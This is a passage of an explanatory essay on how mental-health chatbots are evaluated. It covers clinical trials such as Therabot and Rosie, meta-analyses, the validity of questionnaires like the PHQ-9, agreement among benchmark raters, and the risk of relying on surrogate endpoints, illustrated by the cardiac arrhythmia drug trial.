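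Trials also involve watching for harm. In the Therabot trial, CTBH reports, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. This was the right way to treat the participants, but it means the team measured the effect of Therabot under staff supervision. A company that released a similar chatbot without such staff could not assume that its users would do as well or be as safe.

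### What the chatbot is compared with

A waitlist is cheap and seems fair, since everyone gets the treatment in the end. But it tends to make treatments look better than they are. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere or making changes themselves. Furukawa and colleagues (2014) pooled trials of CBT for depression and found that people on waitlists did worse than people in control groups who had not been promised any treatment. Some of Therabot's lead over its waitlist may have the same cause. Even without this problem, the comparison would only show that Therabot is better than waiting, and most people considering a chatbot have other options, including free ones. In its own summary of the trial, CTBH calls for a future study with an active control.

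Participants' expectations add to the problem. Researchers can blind a drug trial by giving the control group identical pills with no drug in them, so that nobody knows who is getting the treatment. In a chatbot trial, participants know whether they are using a chatbot. The specialists who graded X-rays in the streptomycin trial worked blind, but participants in a chatbot trial usually rate their own mood on questionnaires. Those who like the idea of AI therapy, as most of Kuta's participants did, may report feeling better partly because they expected to, while people on a waitlist don't have that reason to expect improvement.

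Giving a comparison group another treatment that they might expect to help reduces this bias, which is why Kuta's comparison with ChatGPT is useful. For three weeks, the ChatMind group was supposed to complete three structured sessions a week. The ChatGPT group was told to talk to ChatGPT as though it were a therapy chatbot, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The control group only filled in the questionnaires, but everyone was promised access to ChatMind afterwards, so it was effectively a waitlist group.

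Compared with this control group, the ChatMind group's depression scores fell by an extra 2.67 points and the ChatGPT group's by 2.47. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points, with an interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. On this evidence, an app designed for therapy was not noticeably better than a free general assistant. Both chatbots may have helped, or people may have benefited from something the two groups had in common, such as setting aside time to think about their problems or expecting to improve. Another group that spent the same time writing a diary would have helped separate these explanations.

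The trial also measured wellbeing directly, with a five-question index from the World Health Organization. Neither chatbot group improved significantly more than the control group on this index. ChatMind's maker could cite the trial as early evidence about depression but not as evidence that the app improves wellbeing.

Shoshani and colleagues used a more demanding comparator, face-to-face group therapy, in a trial of 995 university students with psychological distress, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, 336 students got a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks, 331 got group therapy and 328 went on a waitlist. At 12 weeks the AI group had lower anxiety scores than the therapy group. In *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, Baranwal (2026) describes the improvements in anxiety and depression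 as modest and reports no serious adverse effects.

This is stronger evidence than an improvement over a waitlist, because both groups were getting help and the trial was large. It does not show that AI is better than a therapist. Group therapy is only one kind of therapy, and it may suit anxious students badly because they have to attend and talk in front of strangers. In Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators describe such a system as "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

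### When a trial finds no difference

In December 2026 Gallagher reported the results of the main trial of Rosie, the maternal-health chatbot, also in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers enrolled 400 women from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie and half joined the monthly book club. After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher than the book club group on the GAD-7 anxiety scale (95% interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale (95% interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and both intervals include zero.

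A result like this can mean that the chatbot doesn't work or that the trial was too imprecise to detect a benefit. Comparing the intervals with the smallest change that matters to patients can help show which. Kuta and colleagues cite thresholds of about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7. The most favourable ends of Rosie's intervals, 1.05 and 0.77 points, are less than a third of these. On the face of it, the trial rules out a meaningful average benefit. But the thresholds describe a change that one person would notice, so they are only a rough guide to averages. An average improvement of one point could come from a few people who improved a great deal.

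But the women had very few symptoms at the start, with median scores of 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7. At least half of them could not have improved by 3.3 or 3.7 points, because their scores would have fallen below zero. A reader could have expected this from the registry. The ClinicalTrials.gov record of *Rosie the Chatbot* lists the trial as accepting healthy volunteers, and the entry criteria on Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot* page set no minimum for symptoms. The trial can't show whether Rosie would help a mother who is already depressed.

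Rosie might still have prevented some healthy women from becoming depressed, and their starting scores don't stop the trial from testing this. At 12 months, the share of women with moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as high in the chatbot group as in the book club. The interval ran from 0.70 to 2.36, so the data are compatible with both a 30% reduction and a doubling. The trial is inconclusive about prevention because too few women became seriously depressed, but it provides fairly firm evidence that Rosie did not improve average symptoms among mostly healthy women.

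Two other features of the trial make the null result less surprising. Norell's team designed Rosie to give reliable information rather than therapy, hoping that women would worry less if their questions were answered. Members of the book club, the comparison group, received a present every month and could contact the staff, which the researchers suggest may have narrowed the gap. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation, because 187 women in the chatbot group, or 98.4%, asked at least one question, although the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45.

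The table sets Rosie's result beside those of the other trials that measured depression with the PHQ-9.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparator | Time of measurement | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults with clinical symptoms | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 3.71 points |
| ChatMind | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.67 points |
| ChatMind | The same adults | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.19 points |
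| Rosie | Mostly healthy mothers and pregnant women | Book club | 12 months | 0.23 points |

The effect is large where the control group got nothing and close to zero where it got something. The four rows can't prove that the comparator is the reason, because the participants and trial lengths also differ. In the two ChatMind rows, though, the same people used the same app for the same three weeks, and only the comparator differs.

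The Rosie trial also shows what can go wrong when researchers look beyond the random comparison. Within the chatbot group, the women who used Rosie most slept half an hour longer than the others and scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety. Neither difference can be attributed to Rosie, because the women decided for themselves how much to use it, and anxious mothers probably have more questions. In the random comparison, women who were pregnant when they joined reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications if they had the chatbot. The researchers treat this finding as a question for further research, because they measured many secondary outcomes and one or two can be expected to differ by chance.

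It is unclear which language model the women used. In the Spanish pilot, which ran from May to October 2025, Rosie ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024. The main trial began in October 2023, so its first participants must have used something else. An earlier pilot, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, describes a program that answered from its own knowledge base in early 2023. The null result therefore doesn't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 would help users, and for the same reason, neither does Therabot's good result.

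### Adding the trials together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into an average, giving more weight to more precise trials. Two meta-analyses published in 2026 cover chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). In both, the chatbots reduced depression on average.

The more favourable of the two meta-analyses, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), combined 29 trials in adults who already had symptoms. It found an effect of 0.55 standard deviations on depression and 0.26 on anxiety, measured with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included only ten trials, with 1,301 participants, and estimated an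 effect of 0.40 on depression and practically zero on anxiety. Yuan, Dong and colleagues urge caution because there were so few trials and the results for depression varied widely.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of trials. Gong and colleagues left out studies whose participants had no symptoms at the start, arguing that such studies could hide a real benefit, and gave two examples. Yuan and colleagues included both, and one of them, a trial in Malawi with 487 people, supplied more than a third of their participants. The Rosie trial raised the same difficulty. Neither choice is wrong, but the resulting estimates apply to different groups of people. Gong's estimate is more relevant to a product for people with depression, and a company that offers its chatbot to everybody should expect a smaller effect.

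An average can also hide how much the trials differ. Gong's team calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect found by a new, similar trial would probably fall. For depression, it ran from a very large benefit of 1.23 to a slight worsening of 0.13. So even if CBT chatbots help on average, the next one may not. The team rated the certainty of its evidence as low or very low, mainly because the trials were at risk of bias and their results differed widely.

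These averages are also hard to apply to current products, because eight of Yuan's ten trials tested an older kind of chatbot that picks its replies from prepared material. Only two tested generative chatbots, and Therabot was not one of them. Generative chatbots may be more helpful because they can respond to what a person has said, but they can also say something harmful that their designers never wrote.

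Writers often quote a figure of 16% to show how little mental health chatbots have been tested. It comes from a systematic review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua and colleagues (2025), who sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 by type of chatbot and stage of testing. Of the studies of chatbots based on large language models, 16% tested clinical efficacy, or whether symptoms improved, and 77% were still at the stage of early technical validation. The 16% is a share of studies, not the share of chatbots that have passed a clinical test, and many chatbots have never been studied. The figure is also out of date, since the review ends before Heinz's team published the Therabot trial and before all the 2026 trials described here.

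### Reporting rules and common weaknesses

Medical journals ask researchers to follow a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). It lists what a paper must include, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups, what the primary outcome was and how many people left at each stage, usually shown in a flow diagram. The diagram for Rosie's Spanish pilot shows that the team assessed 83 women and randomised 30. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for AI products, adds the version of the algorithm, which is the detail a reader would most want to know about the main Rosie trial.

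The checklist helps readers find weaknesses but does not remove them. Kuta and colleagues completed a version of it for digital health studies, and their paper still contains two different dropout figures. Benchmark developers have no equally established checklist for reporting discarded runs.

The weaknesses are familiar from older research on therapy. Many trials are too small. Half of the trials in Yuan's meta-analysis had fewer than 70 participants, and the smallest had 23. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large, and journals have long preferred significant results, so the published effects of small trials tend to be exaggerated.

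Most trials are also short. Those in Yuan's review lasted between one and 16 weeks, and only four followed up with participants afterwards. In Gong's larger collection of trials, the effect on depression shrank from 0.55 at the end of treatment to 0.32 at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. A company that sells a yearly subscription would need evidence over a year, which the Rosie trial provides but most trials do not.

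Finally, the people who test a chatbot have often built it or depend on those who did. The Therabot team tested its own product. Kuta's team recruited some participants through VOS, a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and people who already use one such app may be more inclined than most to like another. This doesn't make a result false. Norell's team, which also developed the chatbot it tested, published a null result after a year of follow-up. Registration helped make that result credible because it left the team little room to present a more flattering outcome as the main one. Independent researchers could provide a stronger check by repeating the favourable trials with an active comparator.

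## Questionnaires, scoring rubrics and automated judges as measuring instruments

Even a trial that assigns people at random and keeps nearly all of them to the end reveals nothing about depression if its questionnaire measures something else. A benchmark depends in the same way on its rubric and on the person or model that applies it. Psychologists expect any such instrument to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and to have construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. The makers of mental health benchmarks have so far put much more work into reliability than into validity.

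### How psychologists tested the PHQ-9

People filling in the PHQ-9 rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each problem, such as low mood, poor sleep or thoughts of suicide, matches one symptom in the American diagnostic manual's definition of major depression. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions.

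To check reliability over time, researchers give people the questionnaire twice, a short while apart, and see how closely the scores match. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* describes a test with a seven-day gap and calls the result excellent. For the Korean version, *Sex differences in type of exercise associated with depression* cites a figure of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match.

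To show that a high score means depression, researchers need an independent diagnosis. For *The PHQ-9* (2001), Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams collected answers from 6,000 patients at 15 clinics, and mental health professionals re-interviewed some of them. With a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire flagged 88% of the people whom the professionals diagnosed with major depression (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 12% of those without the diagnosis (a specificity of 88%). Patients with higher scores also took more sick days and used more health care, which is further evidence of validity because it ties the score to events outside the questionnaire.

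These figures are less impressive for a product anyone can use. Suppose 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9 and 50 have major depression. The questionnaire would flag 44 of the 50, along with 114 of the other 950, so only 28% of the people it flags would have major depression. A company that counted every user with a score of 10 or more would report 158 depressed users instead of 50.

The PHQ-9's accuracy also depends on which diagnosis researchers treat as correct. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of American sleep clinics, summarises a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people. The PHQ-9's sensitivity was 88% when researchers compared it with semi-structured interviews, in which a clinician can follow up an unclear answer, and between 67% and 75% when they compared it with interviews that follow a fixed script.

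The same score may also mean different things in different groups. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* found that the best cut-off in Spanish primary care was 8 rather than 10. The table also includes results from *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* and from a review, *Psychometrics of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) in Uganda*.

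| People tested | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the original study | 10 | 88% | 88% |
| Older people in rural China | 10 | 83% | 95% |
| Older people in rural China | 8 | 97% | 89% |
| HIV patients in Uganda | 10 | 92% | 89% |
| General clinic patients in Uganda | 5 | 67% | 78% |

The two Chinese rows show that lowering a cut-off catches more depressed people but also raises more false alarms. The Ugandan rows are more worrying because the questionnaire worked much less well in one group than in the other, even with a very low cut-off, although both studies used the same language and the same diagnostic interview.

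Some symptoms of depression can have other causes. A mother with a newborn sleeps badly and feels tired whatever her mood, and both add to her PHQ-9 score. In the Rosie trial, this would have inflated scores in both the chatbot group and the book club, so it should not have biased the comparison between them. It could bias a comparison between new mothers and other women.

Trials need a questionnaire that detects recovery as well as illness. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes* found that changes in PHQ-9 scores distinguished patients who were still depressed from those who had partly or fully recovered, as judged by interview. It put the smallest meaningful change for one person at 5 points, higher than the 3.3 points Kuta's team cited. Therabot's average advantage of 3.71 points over its waitlist falls between these thresholds, so whether it counts as meaningful depends partly on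 which is used.

### Scales for wellbeing

A company that says its model supports wellbeing is usually promising something other than less depression, and psychologists measure wellbeing and depression with different scales. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions about how often people feel, for example, left out or close to others. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. The PERMA-Profiler is based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory that wellbeing consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and it gives each a score from 0 to 10.

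These scales are harder to validate than the PHQ-9 because a clinician cannot establish by interview whether someone is truly satisfied with life. Researchers instead check whether scores agree with other scales, with what friends report and with facts such as how often a person sees other people. The scales also have no equivalent of the PHQ-9's cut-off of 10, so when a trial reports that loneliness fell by three points, no one knows quite how much that matters.

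A trial's result can depend on which scale it uses. People's judgements about their whole lives tend to change slowly, so a four-week trial that used only the life-satisfaction scale might miss a real improvement in mood. An average over the five parts of PERMA can hide a decline in one of them. If a companion chatbot raised the scores for positive emotion and engagement by one point each and lowered the score for relationships by one point, the average would still go up.

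Chatbots make loneliness scales harder to interpret, because psychologists wrote the scales when only people could hold a conversation. One item on the UCLA scale is how often respondents feel that there are people they can talk to. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening might or might not count it. If users start to count it, their loneliness scores will improve even if they see no more of other people than before. Whether that is a real improvement depends partly on what loneliness is, which can't be determined from the scale.

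### Measuring agreement between markers

Benchmark makers test their rubrics mainly by checking whether markers agree. A bare percentage is hard to interpret, because two markers who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. ImpactBench, the test built from 809 measures of model behaviour, gives a convenient example. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, outside experts supplied 297 ratings covering 18 of the measures. The majority rating matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, and kappa was 0.667. Rearranging the formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

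(0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.50

So chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, and the judge covered two thirds of the distance from there to 100%.

The judge's match with the expert majority is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts agreed poorly among themselves. MIT Media Lab measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two markers, and found values from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the behaviour. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70. At 0.121 the experts' agreement was barely better than chance, so a judge that matches the majority of such a panel has not matched a settled expert opinion.

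*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement for VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The study simulated 90 conversations between three chatbots and users played by language models. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user towards human help. They rated the chatbot on each point as "best practice", as flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having "high potential for harm", unless the point did not arise. Agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77. An automated judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

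GPT-4o appears to have applied the rubric about as consistently as another clinician would have. When Bentley and colleagues treated it as one more rater beside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. The judge's agreement with a three-person consensus does not show that it is better than a clinician, because a consensus contains fewer slips than any one person's ratings and is therefore easier to agree with.

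When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split, in 63 of 229 disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The four models that Bentley's team tried as automated judges each missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm. A benchmark with such a judge could still compare chatbots fairly well, but it is unsuitable for certifying that a particular chatbot never gives a harmful reply.

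In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, the therapist epachesky objects that a handful of clinicians represent a whole profession, with six for VERA-MH and four for MindEval. The selection seems a bigger problem than the number, because all six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the benchmark. Colleagues who share training and procedures may agree with each other more than clinicians elsewhere would.

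*K-Bench* covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, and the automated judge matched their consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 comparisons. The clinicians matched one another 89.4% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, which is probably very high on some criteria. For example, the judge matched the consensus every time on the criteria for clinical judgement, but models on the K-Bench leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 on those criteria. If the clinicians' transcripts were similar, a judge that passed every reply would have matched the consensus nearly as often. Agreement was lower on how severe a user's suicide risk was, with the judge matching the consensus 77.5% of the time and the clinicians matching one another 65.7% of the time.

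K-Bench also checked whether its simulated patients wrote like real people, which few benchmark makers have tried. It compared the simulated messages with 50 real conversations between users and a voice chatbot called Amanda, and found a large overlap. However, the earlier studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism only of simulated patients who are not in danger, although the benchmark was made for patients who are.

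Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. In *DistressBench*, Scale AI's test of support for people in crisis, some criteria require the model to say that it is not a clinician. Models met them only about 5% of the time. Two markers who each said "met" at random for 5% of replies would agree on 90.5% of all replies, which leaves little room to improve on chance. The clinicians agreed on 92.8%, but their kappa was only 0.274. For criteria about recognising the user's distress, kappa was slightly higher, at 0.332, although the clinicians agreed on only 75.1% of replies. Readers therefore need both raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure to judge reliability.

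### Why agreement is not validity

Clinicians can agree on whether a reply meets a criterion without knowing whether meeting it helps the user. For example, the clinicians nearly always agreed on whether a reply contained a disclaimer about not being a clinician, but such a disclaimer might encourage a suicidal person to seek proper care, or it might feel like a rebuff. The criterion was in most of the rubrics because the instructions to the drafting model had asked for one in every conversation.

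Validity hardly matters for a claim about behaviour, because a reliable count of the replies that show the behaviour is enough. It becomes a problem when the benchmark's name or the company's announcement implies something broader, such as that the model is "safe" or "supportive".

When marking conversations of several turns, Scale AI's team gave credit only for what was in the model's last reply. Under this rule, the judges agreed with clinicians at a kappa of 0.810, compared with 0.612 if a criterion met in any earlier reply also counted. But the team had told the clinicians to mark only the last reply. *DistressBench* acknowledges that the higher agreement therefore shows that the judges followed the same instruction, not that the instruction was right.

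The same clinicians also said whether they would send each reply to the user. Their kappa was 0.640 on the individual criteria but about 0.05, practically chance, on whether to send the reply. The rubric had made them consistent in marking the criteria without giving them a shared view of the reply as a whole. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, by that clinician's own marking, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not send. A higher score is therefore only weakly related to a clinician's willingness to send the reply.

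An instrument that works for people may not work for language models. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues describe a 2025 study that gave three models the Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, which psychologists designed to test human helpers. The test-taker rates possible replies to a suicidal person from −3 to +3. A person who can recognise a good reply has probably learned to give one, but a model may recognise good replies without being able to write them. Flathers and colleagues note a similar gap in medical knowledge tests, where even high scores fail to predict how models perform in open-ended clinical situations.

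This is also common in benchmarks outside mental health. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to MIT Media Lab's summary, only 16.0% included any statistical testing, and they often tested core concepts without defining them precisely. The benchmarks in this section all come with reliability figures, which puts them well above average by that standard. But none has the kind of evidence the PHQ-9 had in 2001, when its developers compared scores with diagnoses and sick days. *K-Bench* states that it did not measure whether people sought help or whether their symptoms changed, and MIT Media Lab calls its own measures "behavioral proxies". A rubric score is therefore a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure used in place of the outcome people care about.

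### What counts as a right reply

In October 2026, TIME magazine covered the DistressBench results in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), with a summary saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The figure most likely to give that impression is 35.3%. It measures something much narrower than the share of suicidal users who got no referral, though it is easy to misread that way.

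Scale AI's team analysed the 36,337 conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the last reply missed at least one resource-related action that the clinician had specified for that conversation. A reply that urged the user to ring a crisis line but left out a safety step could count as a failure. The team checked a random sample of 200 failures and found that in 94.5% of them the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation.

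The table shows how the failure rate changes with the definition of failure. The last three figures are rough estimates, made by applying the shares found in those 200 conversations to all the failures.

| Definition of failure | Share of conversations where the model recognised the crisis |
|---|---|
| The last reply misses at least one specified action | 35.3% |
| The last reply takes none of the specified actions | 22.0% |
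| The last reply offers no route to human help | about 6% |
| No reply offers help adequate to the risk | about 3% |
| No reply offers any route to human help | about 2% |

All five rows describe the same models and conversations. The loosest definition accepts some poor responses, such as telling someone with a suicide plan to talk to a friend, because they offer a route to human help. The strictest definition also has a weakness, since it rests on judgements that nobody has tested. In about a fifth of the multi-turn failures in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it at the end. Repeating it might make people more likely to call, or it might make them feel that the model has stopped listening.

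Longer replies tend to meet more criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which ranked first on DistressBench, typically wrote 747 words, against 320 for the middle model. It fell to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. Still, a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and VERA-MH lowers a chatbot's score for giving resources in an overwhelming way. Two sets of clinicians have therefore built different ideas of a good reply into their tests.

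When psychologists have two measures of the same thing, they expect the results to agree. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on K-Bench's measure of handling risk, yet it scored below the median on DistressBench. This could be because K-Bench gives a model up to 20 turns and rewards it for exploring the danger, while most DistressBench conversations have one or three user messages and the rubrics reward specific actions. The model also returned no text in 7.5% of its DistressBench attempts, apparently because of a filter, and each blank reply scored zero. Without the blanks, its score would have risen from 0.694 to 0.753, above the median of 0.714.

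In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce found that newer models had significantly improved their responses to users in obvious crisis, a more favourable result than Scale AI's. Both findings can be true, because models can improve a great deal and still miss items on a demanding checklist. A company could therefore accurately quote whichever finding suited it.

### The weaknesses of self-report

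Questionnaires have serious faults too. The PHQ-9 relies on people to notice their symptoms, remember two weeks of them and report them honestly, and someone who fears the consequences may deny having suicidal thoughts. Kroenke and colleagues also disclosed that Pfizer, which sold antidepressants, funded the questionnaire's development with a grant. A chatbot company that builds the benchmark for its own product has much the same conflict of interest.

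Questionnaires can also mislead in a subtler way when people's standards change during a study, which psychologists call response shift. After a month of talking about her feelings with a chatbot, a user may recognise as anxiety what she used to call being busy, and her GAD-7 score may rise although she feels no worse. Another user may get so used to a companion that always agrees with him that he expects less from his friends and reports being satisfied with friendships that have weakened.

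Random assignment deals with some of these errors. Poor memory or reluctance to admit to symptoms should affect both groups about equally, and so largely cancel out when researchers compare them. Random assignment doesn't remove errors that the chatbot causes, such as a shift in the standards participants use to rate themselves, or a wish to please the makers of a product they enjoyed. A trial needs a second kind of evidence to address those errors, such as interviews by clinicians who don't know which group a participant was in, or reports from family members, and both cost far more than an online form.

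Researchers also know more about the errors of clinical questionnaires than about those of rubric scores. Independent teams in many countries have compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews, so a reader can look up roughly how often it is wrong and for whom. Published error rates for rubric scores describe how often a judge disagrees with clinicians' marks. To learn how often a high-scoring reply leaves someone no better off, researchers would have to score conversations with real users and then check how those users were doing some weeks later.

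## When a good score fails to predict what happens to people

Medicine uses surrogate endpoints because the outcomes people care about are often slow and expensive to measure. A trial can show within weeks whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, but counting strokes would take far more people and several years. A surrogate has to predict the clinical endpoint, which *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) defines as something that reflects how a patient "feels, functions or survives". But doctors are wary of surrogates, in large part because of a trial from the late 1980s.

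### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with many extra, mistimed heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress those beats, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought a trial would be unethical because some patients would have to go without a treatment that seemed clearly to work.

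The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) under conditions that favoured them. Doctors first checked that a drug could suppress each patient's extra heartbeats, which were the surrogate measure. They then assigned only the patients who passed this check to receive either a drug or a placebo.

In 1989 the trial's organisers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many of those taking the drugs were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the final report on the two drugs, reports the deaths over an average follow-up of ten months.

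| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks that patients survived were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Moricizine was tested in a second trial, which also ended early. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II*, too many patients died of heart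 problems in their first two weeks on it.

No doctor could have learned this from practice. Each one saw patients' heartbeats become regular, and could attribute a later death to the high risk the patient already faced.

Other surrogates have been useful in medicine. Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do reduce strokes and heart attacks. But extra heartbeats had looked just as convincing as these measures, and doctors know that the drugs help because trials counted the strokes and heart attacks.

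### What a valid surrogate has to do

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition. As Weir and Taylor explain it, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, gives two conditions that together are sufficient:

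P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The inequality means that the surrogate must help predict the outcome, as extra heartbeats helped predict sudden death. The equation is much harder to satisfy. Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had must not help us predict the outcome any better. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

The heart drugs removed extra beats but did not reduce deaths among the treated patients. Either the drugs also affected survival in some other way, or having fewer extra beats did not lower the risk of death, or both.

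An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose that over a month, 50% of users who get good replies become less lonely, compared with 30% of those who get poor ones. The old model gives good replies to 40% of its users and the new model to 80%. If Prentice's equation holds, the share of users who become less lonely should rise:

old model: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%

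new model: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

Now suppose the new model is also so absorbing that its users see less of their friends, which lowers the chance of improvement by ten points whatever the quality of the replies:

new model: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

Twice as many users now get good replies, and users who get good replies still do better than those who get poor ones, but fewer users improve overall than before.

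Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways it can arise. First, the treatment may have a separate harmful effect that outweighs the benefit, as in the example above. Second, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Users who can describe their troubles clearly may get better replies and also recover sooner, even if the replies didn't help them. Third, the surrogate may improve in some people while the outcome changes in others. A model that wrote better replies to users who were never in difficulty would get a higher average score even if the few users in real trouble were doing worse.

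The same problem has arisen with a treatment for osteoporosis, as well as with heart drugs. DeMets describes a trial in which 202 postmenopausal women took either fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride increased spinal bone density by 35%, but evidently did not make bone stronger. The women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

Hardly any surrogate could fully meet Prentice's condition, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Statisticians therefore often check instead whether the treatments that had larger effects on the surrogate in past trials also had larger effects on the outcome. This requires a set of trials that measured both, and none of the mental health benchmarks described so far has one.

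### When a score is the outcome itself

When a benchmark score supports a claim about a model's behaviour, the model's replies are the outcome itself, not a surrogate for it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of this kind. Researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations, and checked how urgently it told people to seek care. In 52% of the emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough. Whether the 60 cases were typical is open to dispute, but establishing what the tool recommended does not require following up patients.

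Someone who concludes from the same 52% that half of the people with an emergency would stay at home is using it as a surrogate for what people do. That doesn't follow, because some would go to hospital whatever the chatbot advised, and others would stay at home even if it told them to go.

In one respect, though, a benchmark score is a worse surrogate than extra heartbeats. Researchers measured extra heartbeats in the same people whose deaths they counted, whereas a benchmark measures replies to test messages and involves no users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that the usual check of Prentice's condition is therefore unavailable, because the score and the outcome can't both be observed in the same person.

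In another respect, a benchmark score looks like a better surrogate than extra heartbeats. Extra heartbeats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, but nearly everything a chatbot does to its users happens through its replies. If researchers could account for every word in a user's conversations, Prentice's equation might come close to holding. But a score leaves out most of that information. It doesn't record how many hours the user spent talking, whether she read the reply to the end, or whether she believed it.

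### People using a model that knew the answer

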